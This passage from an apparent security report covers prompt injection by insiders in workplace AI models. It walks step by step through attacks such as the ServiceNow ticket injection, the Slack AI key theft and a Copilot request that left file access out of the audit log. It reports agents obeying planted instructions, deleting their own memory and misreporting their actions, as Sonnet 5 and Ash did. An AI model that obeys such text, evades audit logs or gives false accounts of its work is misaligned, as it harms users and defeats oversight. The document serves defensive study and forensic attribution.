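The difference arises after the agent has read the instruction. Terra, for example, read the swapped-in text in 10 of the 14 outside cases and 9 of the 16 inside ones. It obeyed none of the instructions to send data out and seven of those to leave it inside.

The models' recorded reasoning supports this. DeepSeek saved a client code to the shared folder after concluding this was a harmless file operation. On the same underlying task, it refused to email the user's request to an outside address because of the risk of data theft. GLM put details of the task in a calendar event and considered it ordinary scheduling.

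However, the two groups of instructions also differ in how sensitive the data is. One instruction for sending data out is to forward an email containing a one-time password, while the instructions for leaving it inside include saving the client's country or number of employees, which would look harmless wherever it went. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to what the agent had to disclose. A cleaner experiment would send the same information to both destinations.

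The success rates are also higher than in the main results. For attacks using text already in place, DeepSeek's two figures add up to 16 successes in 30 cases, or 53%, compared with 27% in the main results. The contrast between inside and outside is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

Even with these reservations, the increase from one success in 14 to 15 in 16 is much larger than any effect keywords had. Software that screens outgoing mail would not help either, because nothing leaves the company.

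### A support ticket that collected another ticket's contents

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack in which the attacker's own support ticket was the collection point. ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can read and update those requests. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello set up a test as follows:

1. He made several of ServiceNow's agents available to an administrator. One could read and categorise tickets, and another could read, create and update records.
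2. He created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's.
3. As that user, he filed a ticket with an instruction in its description. It told any agent reading the ticket to copy in the text of another ticket first, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone.
4. The administrator started an agent that read the ticket.
5. The agents followed the instruction with the administrator's rights, which covered both tickets.
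6. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and found the other ticket's contents in it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send data out. AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without asking the user for approval.

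Default settings let the agents enlist one another. Both available language models supported it, and the software put agents from the same channel into one team and marked them as discoverable. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, then updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly, according to The Hacker News. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow did treat a separate Now Assist flaw that AppOmni found as a vulnerability, and patched it in October 2025 with no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

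AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject, having announced a product on 19 November that guards against such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). The case is also a demonstration by a researcher who chose the configuration. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists it as risk research, not an incident.

The low-privileged user didn't need to know the administrator's plans, since an agent that categorises tickets will read whatever ticket it receives. The user did need the number of a ticket they couldn't open, but it was the one just before their own. The account mattered most at the end, when it let the user open their own ticket and read the data. A stranger who submitted the same text through a public form could not have opened the ticket, and would have had to get the data out by email instead.

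ServiceNow has since rebranded Now Assist as Otto, according to Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026). The attack relies on an agent running with the identity of whoever starts it, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026), updated in September, states that this is still the default. An administrator's agent that reads a planted ticket would therefore still have the administrator's rights, unless someone has restricted them.

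Administrators can now do this through role filtering, also called role masking. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) gives the rule:

roles the agent may use = roles of the user who starts it ∩ roles on an approved list

A short approved list should stop an agent from handing out the administrator role. It may not stop the copying, because that uses the same rights the agent needs to read and update tickets.

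New ServiceNow installations also block access to any agent without access rules. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in to this restriction. The restriction would not have affected Costello's test, because access rules determine who may start an agent, and the administrator was allowed to.

The filter's default response to planted instructions is less clear. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025) describes blocking as an option on top of logging, while the 2026 version gives both as the default, except for custom skills and those in the "Platform" group. But ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), updated on the same day in March, still describes logging as the default and blocking as something to configure. It also warns that the filter may miss some attempts. AppOmni reports that the protection was on, but not whether Costello had set it to block,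 so it is unclear whether the newer default would have stopped the ticket.

The most direct remedy is supervised mode, which AppOmni recommends for tools that change records or send email. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that in this mode a person must approve the tool's action before the agent carries it out. The administrator, expecting only a category, would see a request to copy one ticket's text into another. Someone still has to switch supervised mode on for each tool.

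### Being believed

Colleagues may also have credibility with the assistant, the person using it, or both. Yang and colleagues wrote their planted instructions to sound like office routine, such as a review or archiving step that has to come before the analysis. One cited an "archive-access note" and asked for the project's passphrase to be saved in a shared folder. GLM 5.3 Flash saved it there, then completed its task with a full score. Gemini 3.7 Flash saved four copies. Opus 5 refused a similar request, sent in a chat message, because it recognised an attempt to steal credentials.

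Attackers who wanted the agent to run a script succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 when they added a short text file telling the agent to use the script. GPT-5.6 Terra fell for the attack in 60% of 15 cases with the text file and 7% without it. For Kimi K3, the rates were 27% and 7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted both versions every time.

Neither result depends on who the writer is. The archiving instruction gets its authority from the project it mentions, and an outsider who knew the project's vocabulary could put the same words in an email. Yang and colleagues did not vary the author's name, so their figures don't measure whether a colleague's name makes an assistant more compliant.

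*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests of agents that each had an owner but also dealt with other people. The agents complied with most requests from non-owners and refused only those that looked plainly suspicious. One gave a non-owner a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which did not concern that person. If agents in general are this compliant, being trusted by the assistant gives a colleague little advantage over an outsider.

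The person using the assistant is probably harder to persuade, and a colleague's credibility could matter a great deal in persuading them. In the last three rows of APEX-Harm's table of attack types, the user tells the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker controls it. The attacker may have replaced a script made for that task, or offered a general-purpose one through workplace communication.

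GPT-6 Astra didn't carry out the attacker's goal in any of the 120 cases that began with planted text, although it read the instruction in about half of them. When the user asked for the script, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra carried it out every time. In these cases the instruction comes from the user, and developers train models to follow users' instructions.

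Some agents tried to check the script but did so badly. GPT-6 Astra tried to open a compiled program as text, got an error and ran the program in its next step. Opus 5 once issued the commands to run a script and inspect its code in the same message, so its warning came after the damage. Other scripts required an input before they would work. Sonnet 5 looked up the identifier of an email containing a one-time password, gave the identifier to the script and later described this as authentication. In another run, it told the user it had not executed the mail-forwarding code, although the forwarded email was in the mailbox.

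Readable Python scripts had the lowest success rate, or tied for the lowest, in every comparison because agents could inspect the code and refuse. Compiled programs hide their logic, so an insider who expects agents to inspect the code has a reason to use them.

These rates assume the user has already asked for the script. If q is the chance that the user asks and s is the chance that the attack then works, the attacker succeeds with probability q × s. Yang and colleagues measured s, which averages about 78% over the 60 cases, but not q. Suppose Tom would ask for a script from Mara half the time and one from a stranger once in fifty. Mara would then succeed in 39% of attempts and the stranger in less than 2%, with the same script and the same assistant. These values of q are invented, and measuring the real ones would mean testing office workers instead of models.

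## Whether the records tie an act to a person

A company investigating Mara has records with account names in them, which it would lack against a stranger. The accountability argument starts from the claims that the workspace ties each edit to an account and that each account identifies one person. Both are probably true when Mara types a sentence into the wiki on her own laptop. They become doubtful when a colleague changes an agent instead of a page, when several people use one account, or when an agent does the writing.

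### Four records of one theft

Suppose the company stores the invoice page and Tom's list of contractor rates as files in Microsoft 365. Someone notices an odd message in the project mailbox, and an investigator collects the records the systems kept.

| Record | Question it answers | Account in it |
|---|---|---|
| Page history | Who changed the invoice page, when, and to what wording? | Mara |
| Interaction record | Who used Copilot, when, and in which app? | Tom |
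| Retrieval record | Which files did Copilot open to answer? | Tom |
| Tool call, here in the mail log | Which account sent the message, when, and to whom? | Tom |

According to Microsoft, a single audit entry records both the interaction and the retrieval. It lists the user, the time, the app and every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed for its response, and shows whether Copilot read, created or modified each item. Google keeps retrieval records separate from interaction records. Google (2024) announced that the log for Drive, its file storage service, would include an "item content accessed" event for each file that its assistant, Gemini, opens to answer a request.

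Tom's account is in three of the four records, and all three are correct, because the assistant acts with his rights and the log shows the account whose rights the software used. The same happened in AppOmni's ServiceNow test, where agents used the administrator's rights to copy a ticket. Mara used only her right to edit a page, so her name is only in the page history.

An investigator could easily start with the wrong person. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced a playbook for investigating incidents that involve Copilot. Investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and through which service, then check what it accessed, and then look at alerts such as suspected prompt injection. The investigation begins with Tom because he used Copilot and Mara didn't.

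Mara's page appears in the second step, among the files Copilot read. The fields Microsoft lists for each file include its name, address and sensitivity label, but not its author or which version Copilot read. The investigator would have to suspect the page, open its history and find an edit from a week earlier.

An audit log typically records that Mara edited the page, while the wording is in the page's own version history, which may not exist. Notion's *Audit log* says that the events Notion sends to a company's security software cover who did what, when and from where, but contain no page content. Slack has a retention setting for canvases, its shared documents, that keeps the content without tracking edits, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*. If Mara deleted her sentence the day after Tom's question, a company with that setting could prove only that she had edited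 the page.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by the security training company Pistachio, describes how the company's Zack Korman found in July 2025 that Copilot could read a file without the audit log naming it. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it for him. Microsoft records this differently from a user opening the file directly, which would help Tom show that he never opened the list of rates himself. When Korman also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log no longer showed the access. This worked on any file he could open, and he had found it by accident while trying to generate log entries for a product.

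Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Microsoft first gave as its reason that customers had nothing to install, and later that the flaw was not "critical". On a 14 August call, it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

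The fix seems to work. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, a request to summarise a document without linking to or citing it produced audit records that named the files. But the fix can't restore entries that Microsoft never made. A company investigating a theft from spring 2025 might find no sign that Copilot opened the list of rates, and wrongly conclude that Copilot wasn't involved.

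Korman typed the request himself, but Mara could have included the same request in her planted sentence. Pistachio did not test whether this would work. If it did, the flaw would have mattered more, because she could then have removed the entry that leads from Tom's answer to her page.

Copilot's flaw concerned what the assistant read, so it left the tie between edit and account intact. Another flaw broke that tie. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, and anyone with the Editor role on an agent can change it for everyone who uses it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change did not appear in the audit log, although Microsoft had documented them as logged:

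- changes to whether users must log in to the agent
- changes to App Insights, a monitoring service that can store the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other people in the company
- publishing a new version of the agent

The researchers built a test agent, made all four changes and waited 24 hours. The log contained the agent's creation and some general calls to the service, but none of the four changes.

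Datadog also worked out how an attacker could use these gaps. An editor could remove the login requirement, turn off the storage of conversations and publish the new version. The editor could then question the agent anonymously from outside the company to extract its data. Microsoft records interactions only when the user is logged in, so these conversations would leave no interaction record either.

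This attacker is an authenticated colleague who makes the edit from a company account, but the log would have no entry tying the edit to that account. An investigator could still find out who had signed in to Copilot Studio around that time, though in a company with many agent builders this would produce a list of suspects.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and by mid-October all four changes appeared in the log. In November, the changes to the login requirement and the storage of conversations, the two an attacker would most want to hide, were missing again. After more fixes, one of the two appeared some of the time. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but Datadog still observed it when it published that month. Datadog sells monitoring software that relies on these logs, so it has an interest in the subject, but Microsoft confirmed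 the original fault.

Two cases are too few to show how often log entries go missing, but both teams came across the problem while working on something else, which is not reassuring.

### What the suites record now

| Suite | Who appears in the record | What the assistant read | Text of the request | Flag for suspected injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user, plus an agent's ID where there is one | Every file, email or other item | Kept outside the audit log | One for each item read |
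| Google Gemini | The user | One Drive event for each file | Not among the listed fields | Not among the listed fields |
| Slack | The user, with Slackbot marked as the acting agent | Events for AI apps that read channels, threads or canvases | A pointer to the conversation | None among the AI events |
| Notion | The person, integration or agent | Pages read by integrations and outside AI tools | Not among the listed events | None among the page and workspace events |

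Microsoft is the only one of the four that documents a flag for planted text. Each item that Copilot reads has a true-or-false field for a "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. If the field were true for the invoice page, the investigator would know to open that page, and its history would lead to Mara. If it were false, the investigator would learn little, because the field is false for both harmless pages and missed attacks.

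A separate field marks attempts to get around the model's rules in the user's own prompt. Tom's question about invoices would give no reason to set it. Microsoft's playbook treats a positive value as a possible attack that still needs confirming, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*.

Microsoft's audit log identifies each prompt and response by a number but does not contain their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says this is deliberate and directs investigators to find the text through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting material for legal and compliance cases, or DSPM for AI, another compliance product. Office 365 for IT Pros found the text in the user's mailbox, in records that also listed the files Copilot had consulted.

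The investigator could therefore recover Tom's question, the answer and the list of files. Mara's sentence would not be in any of them unless Copilot repeated it. To read it, the investigator would need the page as it was when Copilot opened it.

Google records less about the interaction itself. The message in the administrator's console is "{actor} used Gen AI in {app_name}", according to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user's email address, the kind of action, the application, the time and the device, among other fields. None of the listed fields identifies a file, though Google notes that the list is not exhaustive. An investigator would presumably have to match the Gemini entry with the Drive events by account and time, which is harder if Tom's assistant opened many files that morning. Google keeps the Gemini entries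 for up to 180 days.

Slack is better at separating Tom from his assistant. When Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, edits a canvas for a user, the log entry lists Slackbot as the acting agent and gives the channel and time of the related message, so an investigator can find the conversation behind the edit. Slack also logs separate events when outside AI apps read a channel or send a message on a user's behalf. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a similar design, in which one field marks the actor as an AI agent and another identifies the agent session if the action came from one.

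Notion administrators can filter the log by person, integration or agent, and still search for people who have left. Notion's *Audit log events* lists an event for an agent viewing a web address. If Tom's agent had opened an outside page shortly before a theft, that entry would give investigators reason to consider a stranger as well as a colleague.

Whether a company has these records depends partly on what it pays for. Slack offers audit logs only on its Enterprise subscriptions. Notion does too, and starts recording on the day the customer upgrades. Microsoft includes Copilot's entries in its standard auditing, but it charges separately for records of other companies' AI applications and doesn't create them until the customer turns on billing. A firm on a cheaper plan may know Mara's name but have no log connecting her to an edit.

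### From the account to one person

Even if the records are complete and the edit to the invoice page came from Mara's account, the company still has to show that Mara was using the account.

When someone logs in, the browser stores a token so that the user does not have to enter a password for every page. An attacker who copies Mara's token can act as her without logging in, and the wiki records the edits as hers. Other details in the logs can help to distinguish her edits from the attacker's. Notion's log includes the network address where available, and Google's Gemini log includes the device and its operating system. An edit from a computer Mara has never used would support her denial, while one from her own laptop would count against her. However, malware on her laptop, or a colleague using it while it was unlocked, would leave the same entry.

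Shared accounts are a simpler problem because the record never distinguished the people. Suppose four receptionists use one account to keep the visitor wiki up to date. If nothing else separates them, the company can only guess, with a one in four chance of being right. That would cut the 12.5% chance of punishment in the earlier illustration to about 3%, and the loss would have to be more than 32 times the gain, instead of eight, to make the attack not worth attempting.

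Software accounts can similarly hide who did something. When someone uses a Notion administrator token, the log names a bot as the actor. This separates automated work from manual work, but the company needs its own record of who was running the automation. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook also warns about agents that don't require users to log in, because investigators may be unable to connect the activity to a named person.

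Notion limits this problem for agents whose owners have left the workspace. Such an agent stops running after seven days unless it gets a new owner, according to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*. Until then, it can act with no current employee responsible for it.

The log may not name the consultant from another firm. As of 2024, Google's Drive log showed people outside the company as anonymous unless someone had shared the file with them individually or through a group. A consultant who edits through a general link would look much like an anonymous outside author, even if everyone in the project knows who they are.

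### Six agents and twenty researchers

Agents that take requests from several people can misidentify who is speaking to them even when the underlying records are right, as *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, shows. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants. The agents had memory that lasted between conversations, their own email accounts, an unrestricted command line and access to Discord, a group chat service. Everyone except an agent's owner counted as a non-owner.

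The researchers looked for individual failures under realistic conditions. Their study shows that these failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded.

That researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It prepared to shut itself down, deleted the files containing its memory and settings, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

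Discord had the correct user ID throughout, so an investigator with access to it could have connected the deletion to the researcher's account, regardless of what Ash believed. Ash's mistake was in authorisation, because it decided what the person could do from a name that anyone could change. The paper suggests storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This should help on Discord but is harder when an agent works across several services with different kinds of ID.

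After the two weeks, another researcher used the same impersonation to report a fabricated emergency, claiming that a named person was threatening the owner, and told Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed its full mailing list, and within minutes recipients were asking about the message. The email showed Ash as the sender, and Ash had recorded the request as coming from Chris, so neither record named the researcher who made the accusation.

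People got private emails from the agents without impersonating anyone. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after that person complained about a lost message, blamed Ash for breaching privacy and said time was short. When asked for more, Ash also supplied the contents of nine emails unrelated to the requester. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email when asked, without removing the number, bank details or medical information.

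In cases like these, the mail system can show only that the agent opened and sent the messages. The name of the person who asked is in the chat log. A company that keeps the two logs separately would need to match them by time, unless the record of the action links to the conversation, as in Slack.

The case of the jointly written "constitution" is closest to what Mara did. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write rules for running the Discord server. The rules were in a GitHub Gist, an online file that the non-owner could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The non-owner later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules. On a "security test day", it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server after the non-owner added a list of banned members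 and asked it to enforce the bans. Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked.

This attack would defeat an audit trail that covers only the workspace. The trail would show Ash saving a link to a document it had helped write, which was harmless at the time. The non-owner made the harmful edits later on GitHub, under whatever account they used there. At the time of the harm, the non-owner's only act in the workspace's records would be a Discord message reminding Ash to check its rules, which is an unremarkable request.

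Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2026, and much stronger models are now available. The setup was also more permissive than a workplace suite. Copilot identifies Tom by his login, so Mara would not gain his permissions by changing her display name. The findings apply more directly to an agent that takes requests from everyone in a shared channel and relies on display names to tell them apart.

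Agents also had trouble checking whether an account had been stolen. One researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account. It replied that it was still Andy, and an impostor would have said the same. Companies can avoid this problem by confirming an identity through something the suspected intruder doesn't control, such as a phone call or a visit to the person's desk.

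### "My assistant wrote it"

Suppose the planted sentence came from Mara's account, and she was the only person using it, but her agent wrote the sentence. She can say she never saw it. This may be true if the agent copied it from elsewhere, as Copilot did in Måløy's demonstration.

Slack's log could at least confirm that Slackbot made the edit. The investigator should then check the conversation that led to it. If Mara's request contains the sentence, or asks for something with the same purpose, her defence fails. If she asked only for a tidier invoice page, the sentence came from somewhere else, and the investigator has to look at what the agent read.

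Slack normally shows the user a preview before Slackbot updates a canvas, and it logs updates that skip the preview as a separate event. Mara's claim is more plausible if the update skipped the preview, because approving a preview that included the sentence would have given her a chance to read it.

A dishonest colleague could prepare for these checks. Mara could put the instruction in a document outside the company and ask her agent to summarise it on the wiki. Her request would look innocent, and the company's own records might not be enough to distinguish her from a victim whose agent had read a stranger's page. The plan would fail if the agent didn't copy the instruction, which a resistant model might not do, and a link between her and the outside document would expose her.

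The lack of an agent marker doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. If Mara pastes in text that an assistant drafted, the page history shows an ordinary edit by Mara. An agent that controls her browser also works in her logged-in session, and the wiki may be unable to tell its clicks from hers. She could therefore be telling the truth when she says an assistant wrote the sentence, even if nothing in the log supports her.

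A company could restore a clear link from the text to a person by making each employee responsible for anything their agent posts. But that employee would sometimes be the victim of someone else's attack. A company that knows this will probably be reluctant to impose a severe penalty, so the rule is better suited to taking away an agent's editing rights than to dismissing the employee.

*Agents of Chaos* raises the same problem for an incident in which the agent Ash disabled its own email setup at a non-owner's request, to protect a secret she had told it. The fault could lie with the non-owner, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent an unrestricted command line, or the company that trained the model. The paper does not assign blame, and concludes that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs.

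The same incident is a reason not to settle Mara's case by asking her agent what happened. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent's explanation is generated text and can be wrong about the agent's own actions. The stored request and the surrounding software's log entries are better evidence of whether Mara asked for the sentence.

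## Tracing an assistant's action to the text that caused it

Knowing that Mara's account made the edit, and that Mara was using it, helps only if someone already suspects the edit. In an ordinary week Tom's assistant reads passages by dozens of named colleagues, and the names don't show which passage made the assistant send a message. The accountability argument therefore also needs its third premise, that investigators can trace the harm to the edit.

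### A public channel with one member

A flaw in Slack AI shows how the trail can break. PromptArmor, a security company, found the flaw in August 2024 and demonstrated it as follows:

1. A user saves an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, stays its only member, and posts an instruction meant for Slack AI.
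3. The user asks Slack AI for the key. Its search covers public channels the user has never joined, so it retrieves both messages.
4. Slack AI follows the instruction and shows an error message with a link for logging in again. The web address behind the link contains the key.
5. If the user clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server.

The answer cited only the user's own private channel. The attacker's message was missing from the first page of search results, so a user who checked the source would have found only their own note. In a second demonstration, Slack AI put a phishing link into a summary of a manager's messages, this time citing the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

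PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the reference in PromptArmor's first video named a public channel, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". This was true, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a message in such a channel could affect someone else's answer. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

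PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) described the attacker as someone with an existing account in the same workspace who could phish users for certain data in very limited circumstances. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attacker in the Slack case was thus an authenticated colleague, and an investigator would presumably have found an account name beside the message, but the message itself was hard to find. The best lead was the link, because it contained the attacker's web address. Mara needs no link because she collects her result in an internal mailbox, so an investigator would not have that lead.

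A model's citations are generally weak evidence of what caused its action. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that ask the model to cite the passages behind its answer, and found that planted instructions can make it cite the wrong ones. It is more reliable to change what the model reads and see whether it still does the same thing.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest such method is leave-one-out. Investigators take the passages the model read, remove one, run the model again and compare the result with the original. They put the passage back and repeat this for the next one. If O is the output under investigation, the score of passage i is

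s(i) = p(O | all passages) − p(O | all passages except i),

where p is the probability that the model produces O. A large drop means that the output depended on that passage.

With some hosted models, investigators can't read this probability directly and have to estimate it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose Mara's sentence works in one run out of four. Five reruns with nothing removed would all fail to reproduce the theft 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and someone might wrongly conclude that the passages were harmless. With 20 reruns, that chance falls to 0.3%. Testing five passages plus the original set, with 20 runs each, would take 120 runs in a copy of the system whose mail tool doesn't send anything.

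Leave-one-out fails when two passages can each produce the output alone. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks when the second season of a television series comes out. One passage gives the date, and another contains an instruction to output the same date. Removing either passage changes little because the other is still there, so both score close to zero.

### Five passages, two of which act together

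Suppose Tom's question retrieves five passages from the wiki. Ravi, an accountant, wrote one of them years ago, and it tells readers to complete the current invoice checklist before approving anything. The second is that checklist, which Mara wrote, and one item tells readers to send the contractor rates to the project mailbox. The other three passages are irrelevant. The assistant sends the rates only if it has read both Ravi's page and Mara's, and for simplicity, assume it always sends them in that case.

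Removing either Ravi's page or Mara's prevents the theft, so under leave-one-out both pages score 1 and the other three passages score 0. This flags Mara's page but gives Ravi's innocent page the same score. Testing each passage alone would be worse, because neither page is enough to cause the theft by itself and all five passages would score 0.

Now suppose Mara puts the same checklist on another page, and this copy replaces one of the irrelevant passages. If investigators remove either copy, the assistant still reads the other and sends the rates. Both of Mara's pages score 0 and Ravi's still scores 1, so leave-one-out attributes the action only to Ravi.

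This would take Mara one more edit, and many wikis contain duplicates anyway. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also notes that retrieval systems in general don't reliably filter out repeated sentences, so leave-one-out is faster but less robust. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same weakness when it scored cooperating AI agents instead of passages. If each agent has an identical clone, removing one changes little because the clone does its work.

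Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with duplicates better. Imagine adding the five passages one at a time in a random order, and giving a point to the passage that completes the theft. A passage's Shapley value is its average score over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(passages before i, plus i) − v(passages before i)].

The sum covers all n! orders, and v is the probability of the theft with a given set of passages. Here only the relative order of Ravi's page and Mara's two copies matters, so there are six cases. Ravi's page completes the theft in the four cases where it doesn't come first. Each copy completes it in one case, when it comes after Ravi's page and before the other copy.

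Wang and colleagues adjust this method by averaging only the largest scores, for example the top 20%, because the full average can hide a passage that matters only in certain combinations. Each copy of Mara's gets a score of 1 for 20 of the 120 orders, so its average over the top 24 is 20/24, or 0.83.

| Passage | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Average of top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi's page | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
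| Mara's checklist | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Mara's copy | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Each irrelevant passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column separates the three pages involved in the theft from the two that weren't. Ravi's page still has the highest score, which isn't an error because the theft did depend on it. The scores measure how much the output depended on a text, not what its author intended, so someone has to read the three pages to see that only Mara's asks for the rates.

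The better scores also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs every combination of passages, which means 32 for five passages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) likewise describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Wang and colleagues therefore score whole groups of passages, discard the low-scoring groups, split the rest in half and repeat. In one test this found 89% of the planted texts.

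### RAGOrigin

These methods start from passages the model is known to have read, whereas RAGOrigin searches the whole document collection. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Who Taught the Lie?* for cases in which someone has planted texts to make an assistant give a wrong answer. RAGOrigin needs the user's question, the wrong answer and the collection, but no access to the model's inner workings. It has three steps.

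To narrow down which texts could have caused a wrong answer, RAGOrigin ranks every text by its similarity to the question and splits the list into groups of five, the number of texts the assistant normally retrieves. It gives the model the question with one group at a time, starting from the top, and another model judges whether each response matches the wrong answer. The search stops when half of the groups tested have reproduced the wrong answer. If the top group does and the next one doesn't, ten candidates remain. If the top two groups both do, the search continues until at least two groups have failed to reproduce it, which leaves at least 20 candidates.

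RAGOrigin also examines texts the assistant didn't read, because an attacker may have planted extra ones. If the company deletes only the five top-ranked texts that the assistant read, a planted text ranked sixth moves up and the assistant gives the wrong answer again.

**Scoring responsibility.** Each candidate u gets three scores:

- ES(u) is the similarity between the text and the question, as the search engine measures it.
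- SC(u) is how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text.
- GC(u) is how well the same model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

The scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each into standard deviations above or below the average for the candidates. The responsibility score is the mean of the three results:

RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3.

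**Setting the threshold.** The investigator doesn't know how many texts the attacker planted, so a fixed cutoff would be arbitrary. RAGOrigin instead uses k-means clustering to split the candidates into two groups by score, and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They used nine published attacks, with five planted texts per question, and collected 100 successful attacks for each combination. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. Each case took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

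The table gives the error rates of four methods on one collection, Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG plants texts that lead to a false answer, and Phantom makes the assistant refuse to answer.

| Method | PoisonedRAG: harmless texts flagged | PoisonedRAG: planted texts missed | Phantom: harmless texts flagged | Phantom: planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | 5% | 0% | 2% | 79% |
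| ContextCite | 28% | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| AttriBoT | 32% | 37% | 47% | 47% |

AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, and ContextCite estimates each passage's effect by removing random combinations of passages. Zhang and colleagues attribute both methods' poor results to relying on a single measure. RAGForensics, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, asks a language model which texts look planted. It failed against Phantom because the instructions in the planted texts misled that model too. An investigator who gives Mara's page to an assistant and asks whether it is suspicious runs the same risk.

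RAGOrigin also did well when two planted texts worked only as a pair. In the worst of the five collections, it flagged 4% of the harmless texts and missed 2% of the planted ones. A text from such a pair may score low on GC because it doesn't produce the wrong answer on its own. But the researchers put the target question at the start of each planted text, which should have kept the texts' similarity scores high.

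Mara's page would probably be harder to pick out, because she doesn't know Tom's exact words and her page resembles the other invoice pages, which also match his question. Because the answer Tom got was correct, investigators would have to give RAGOrigin the odd message instead of a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Another difficulty is that the clustering step always puts some texts in the suspicious group, even if nobody attacked. Zhang and colleagues suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the model is at fault. This check recognised 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. It wouldn't recognise an honest mistake on a wiki page, though, such as an outdated bank account number. RAGOrigin would flag that page, and its author would be wrongly suspected of an attack.

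Zhang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could report false errors so that the company deletes harmless documents, and they recommend that a person check the results. This check matters more in a workplace, because a false report could also get an innocent colleague into trouble.

### From the page to the sentence

A wiki page may have ten editors, so a method that identifies only the page leaves ten suspects. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a system called RAGCharacter that searches for the exact words responsible. While the assistant runs, the system records the passages in the prompt. If someone later reports a bad answer, it replays the recorded prompt with parts masked:

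1. It masks up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the bad answer most.
2. It masks up to five sentences in that passage, then up to 12 shorter phrases.
3. It repeatedly halves the best phrase, keeping the part whose removal still suppresses the answer.
4. If the bad answer persists, it leaves those words masked and starts again, for up to three rounds.

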